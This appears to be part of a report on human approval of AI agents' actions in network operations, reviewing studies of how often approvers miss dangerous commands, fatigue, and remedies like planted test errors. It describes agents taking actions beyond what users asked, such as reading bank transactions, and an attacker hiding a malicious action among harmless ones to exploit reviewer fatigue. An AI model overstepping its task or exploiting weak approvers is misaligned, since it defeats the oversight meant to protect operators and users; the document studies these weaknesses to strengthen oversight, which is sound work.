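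An operator should therefore measure the whole handover. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long a person takes to acknowledge a request, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. An engineer who acknowledges an alert within 30 seconds may need another 15 minutes to understand it.

### What older research found about people and alarms

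In the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge used the phrase "ironies of automation" to describe how operators lose the experience they need to step in when a machine fails, because the machine has taken over the routine work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises later research on automation bias, in which people doing aviation and monitoring tasks overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. The report also cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

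The layout of the screen matters for network approvals. If "approve" takes one click and "reject" opens a form with six fields, the network operator has made it easier to approve a faulty action than to reject it.

Control rooms also get too many warnings. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to investigate them. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, whose false alarms must be rare and actionable.

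People miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, and researchers have found this effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews remedies that researchers have tried. Making people wait before they could answer did not remove the effect, and the evidence on having two people search is mixed. These studies tested visual search, which is a different task from reading a router's configuration. But errors also become rarer for a human approver as an AI system's proposals improve.

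### How often people approve an AI agent's mistakes

The most direct figures concern Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Anthropic's earlier article on the same feature gave 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if one request in 100 were harmful, a perfect approver would still approve 99%.

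Anthropic had a research firm test whether people were really checking permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a separate model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

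The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so the human approvers added almost nothing. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Still, the true catch rate could be much higher than the measured 13.6% and approval would still look unreliable.

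Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This fits Wu's case for quality gates, but it doesn't show that people find more errors in plans, since users may reject a sound plan when they want something else.

Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven actions. They approved a call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time, so they probably approved some of the actions deliberately.

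Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a harder kind of error, defects that pass automatic checks. They gave 36 people with a basic knowledge of Python six tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained such a defect. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

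| Experiment | Who reviewed | What was wrong | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid professional testers | A clearly dangerous command | 86% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | A defect that passed the checks | 61% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | An action beyond the task | 40% |

A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants in the Python study fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Eleven cases are too few for a firm estimate, but a drop that fast would be a problem for an operator who relies on the last outage to keep approvers alert.

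Field data show a slower change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people declined in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which they attribute mostly to longer queues.

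### Whether network engineers would do better

No comparable experiment exists for network operators. Bilal and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2026, found no study devoted to how people perform over time alongside a language-model agent in live operations. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) observed 105 network engineers who used a chatbot to build and run a large demonstration network. Of the answers the engineers evaluated, they rated 68.1% as good, and 85.1% of the commands ran without syntax errors. But a command with correct syntax can still disconnect a town, and the study didn't measure whether the engineers would have noticed such an error.

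Engineers are likely to do better than paid testers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of automation bias and found the effect weak or absent where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found a strong effect had used online workers with no stake in the answer. In the Python experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An operator should therefore choose approvers for their knowledge of routing rather than how often they have used the agent.

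Network approvals come less often than a coding agent's permission requests, which can reach hundreds a day. An engineer who reviews four routing changes in a shift has time to read them.

Approving a network change is also harder because the danger often depends on the network's state, whereas the testers' dangerous command was visible in the text. A command to reset a router session looks the same whether the backup path is working or down. Attention and expertise help an approver use the available evidence, but they don't make up for a missing reading.

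These results matter for the earlier choice about resetting a session when the backup is out of sight. With a 1% chance of a dead backup and a harm of 5,000 units, acting alone cost 50 units on average, while having an engineer do the whole job by hand cost 40. Asking for approval costs 20 for the delay, plus 50 times the share of harmful requests that approvers let through:

| Share of harmful resets that approvers let through | Average cost of asking for approval | Cheapest option |
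|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.5 | Approval |
| 40%, as in Yan's experiment | 40 | Approval and manual work are equal |
| 61%, as in the Python experiment | 50.5 | Manual work |
| 86%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 63 | Manual work |

If approvers were as poor as Anthropic's testers, asking them would be worse than letting the agent act alone. Network engineers may well be much better, but an operator that hasn't measured its own approvers doesn't know which row applies to it.

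### Fewer requests

Critics of human approval say it becomes a formality. The evidence mostly supports them when people approve a long stream of small actions. The usual reply is to send approvers fewer requests, so they have time to read each one.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled reviewer fatigue using 125 actions by a coding agent and a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. A guard decided which actions to send to the reviewer. When it sent all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent 64%, 42% got through. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones. With a guard that escalated most routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that escalated about a quarter of routine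 actions, that chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. As Turan acknowledges, these results depend on the assumed rate of tiring, so they show how fatigue could make more oversight less safe but not how quickly real engineers tire.

Yan's experiment with people is less encouraging. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. For another group, a model screened the actions and passed on only ten, seven of them excessive. This group approved 46% of those seven, a slightly higher rate than in the group that saw all 18 actions.

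These people were no more careful when they received fewer requests, even when most of the requests deserved a refusal. However, the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to test fatigue over a working day. A network operator should still reduce the number of requests by using fixed rules to decide as many cases as possible. The people writing those rules shouldn't default to asking a person whenever they can't agree.

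### Better evidence on the screen

Bilal and colleagues want approvers to see the scope of a change, any failed checks, the remaining uncertainty and the conditions for rollback. This is sensible, but a clearer display may not be enough to help them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that lists a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Twelve people used it to check the agent's answers. They found errors faster than with the existing display, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

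In earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. An agent's account of its reasoning can therefore persuade an approver without providing any evidence about the network. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its classifier reads so that they can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. An operator could similarly show approvers the exact change and the readings first, and the agent's argument only after they have formed a view.

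Giving approvers a specific check to perform would probably help more. Participants in the Python experiment spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but many of those who missed defects had run only general checks that could not have revealed them. Before approving a session reset, an engineer might have to send a test message over the backup path and record the result. This takes a minute and can reveal a failed backup that the old readings would not show.

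### Practice in manual operation

Approvers also need to know the work well enough to refuse. Bilal and colleagues recommend regular manual exercises, training on replays of past incidents, and audits in which engineers reconstruct why a change happened. An operator could have each approver make a routine routing change without the agent once a month, and practise handling at least one fault in which half the telemetry disappears. Approvers would then have recent experience of the situation where they are most likely to need it.

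The case for having operators practise manual changes is based on common sense and experience with older automation. Bilal and colleagues say only that such exercises may limit the loss of skill, and they call for long-term studies. The exercises also take working time, and manual changes on a live network can introduce errors, so most exercises are better done on a laboratory copy.

### Planted test errors

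Airports have a more direct way to keep screeners alert and measure how well they do. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports project pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners then see threats more often and learn at once whether they caught them.

Becker and colleagues tested the principle with 102 students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one, and told participants afterwards where it was, participants missed fewer Ts in the ordinary displays. A second experiment with two different targets showed that participants improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers had planted. Test errors for a network should therefore vary, and could include a missing filter, the wrong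 router, an old reading with a plausible value, and a backup path that doesn't exist.

That experiment added many extra displays with targets, which raised the share of displays containing a target from 10% to 25%. If an approver handles 100 real requests a week and one of them is harmful, the operator would have to plant 32 harmful test requests to reach the same share. Nearly a quarter of the approver's work would then be tests, which few operators would accept.

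A smaller number of planted errors is still enough to measure an approver's performance. If an approver refuses 29 planted errors in a row, the operator can be 95% confident that this person lets through fewer than 10% of errors of that kind. At one a week, that takes about seven months. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends such tests, with a block that stops a planted action from running even if the approver accepts it. It also recommends that organisations track how quickly people approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and the quality of a sample of their reviews.

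The same paper rightly concludes that if approvals turn out to be a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. The operator should then judge the agent as if it were acting alone, and either strengthen the approval step or give the job back to an engineer.
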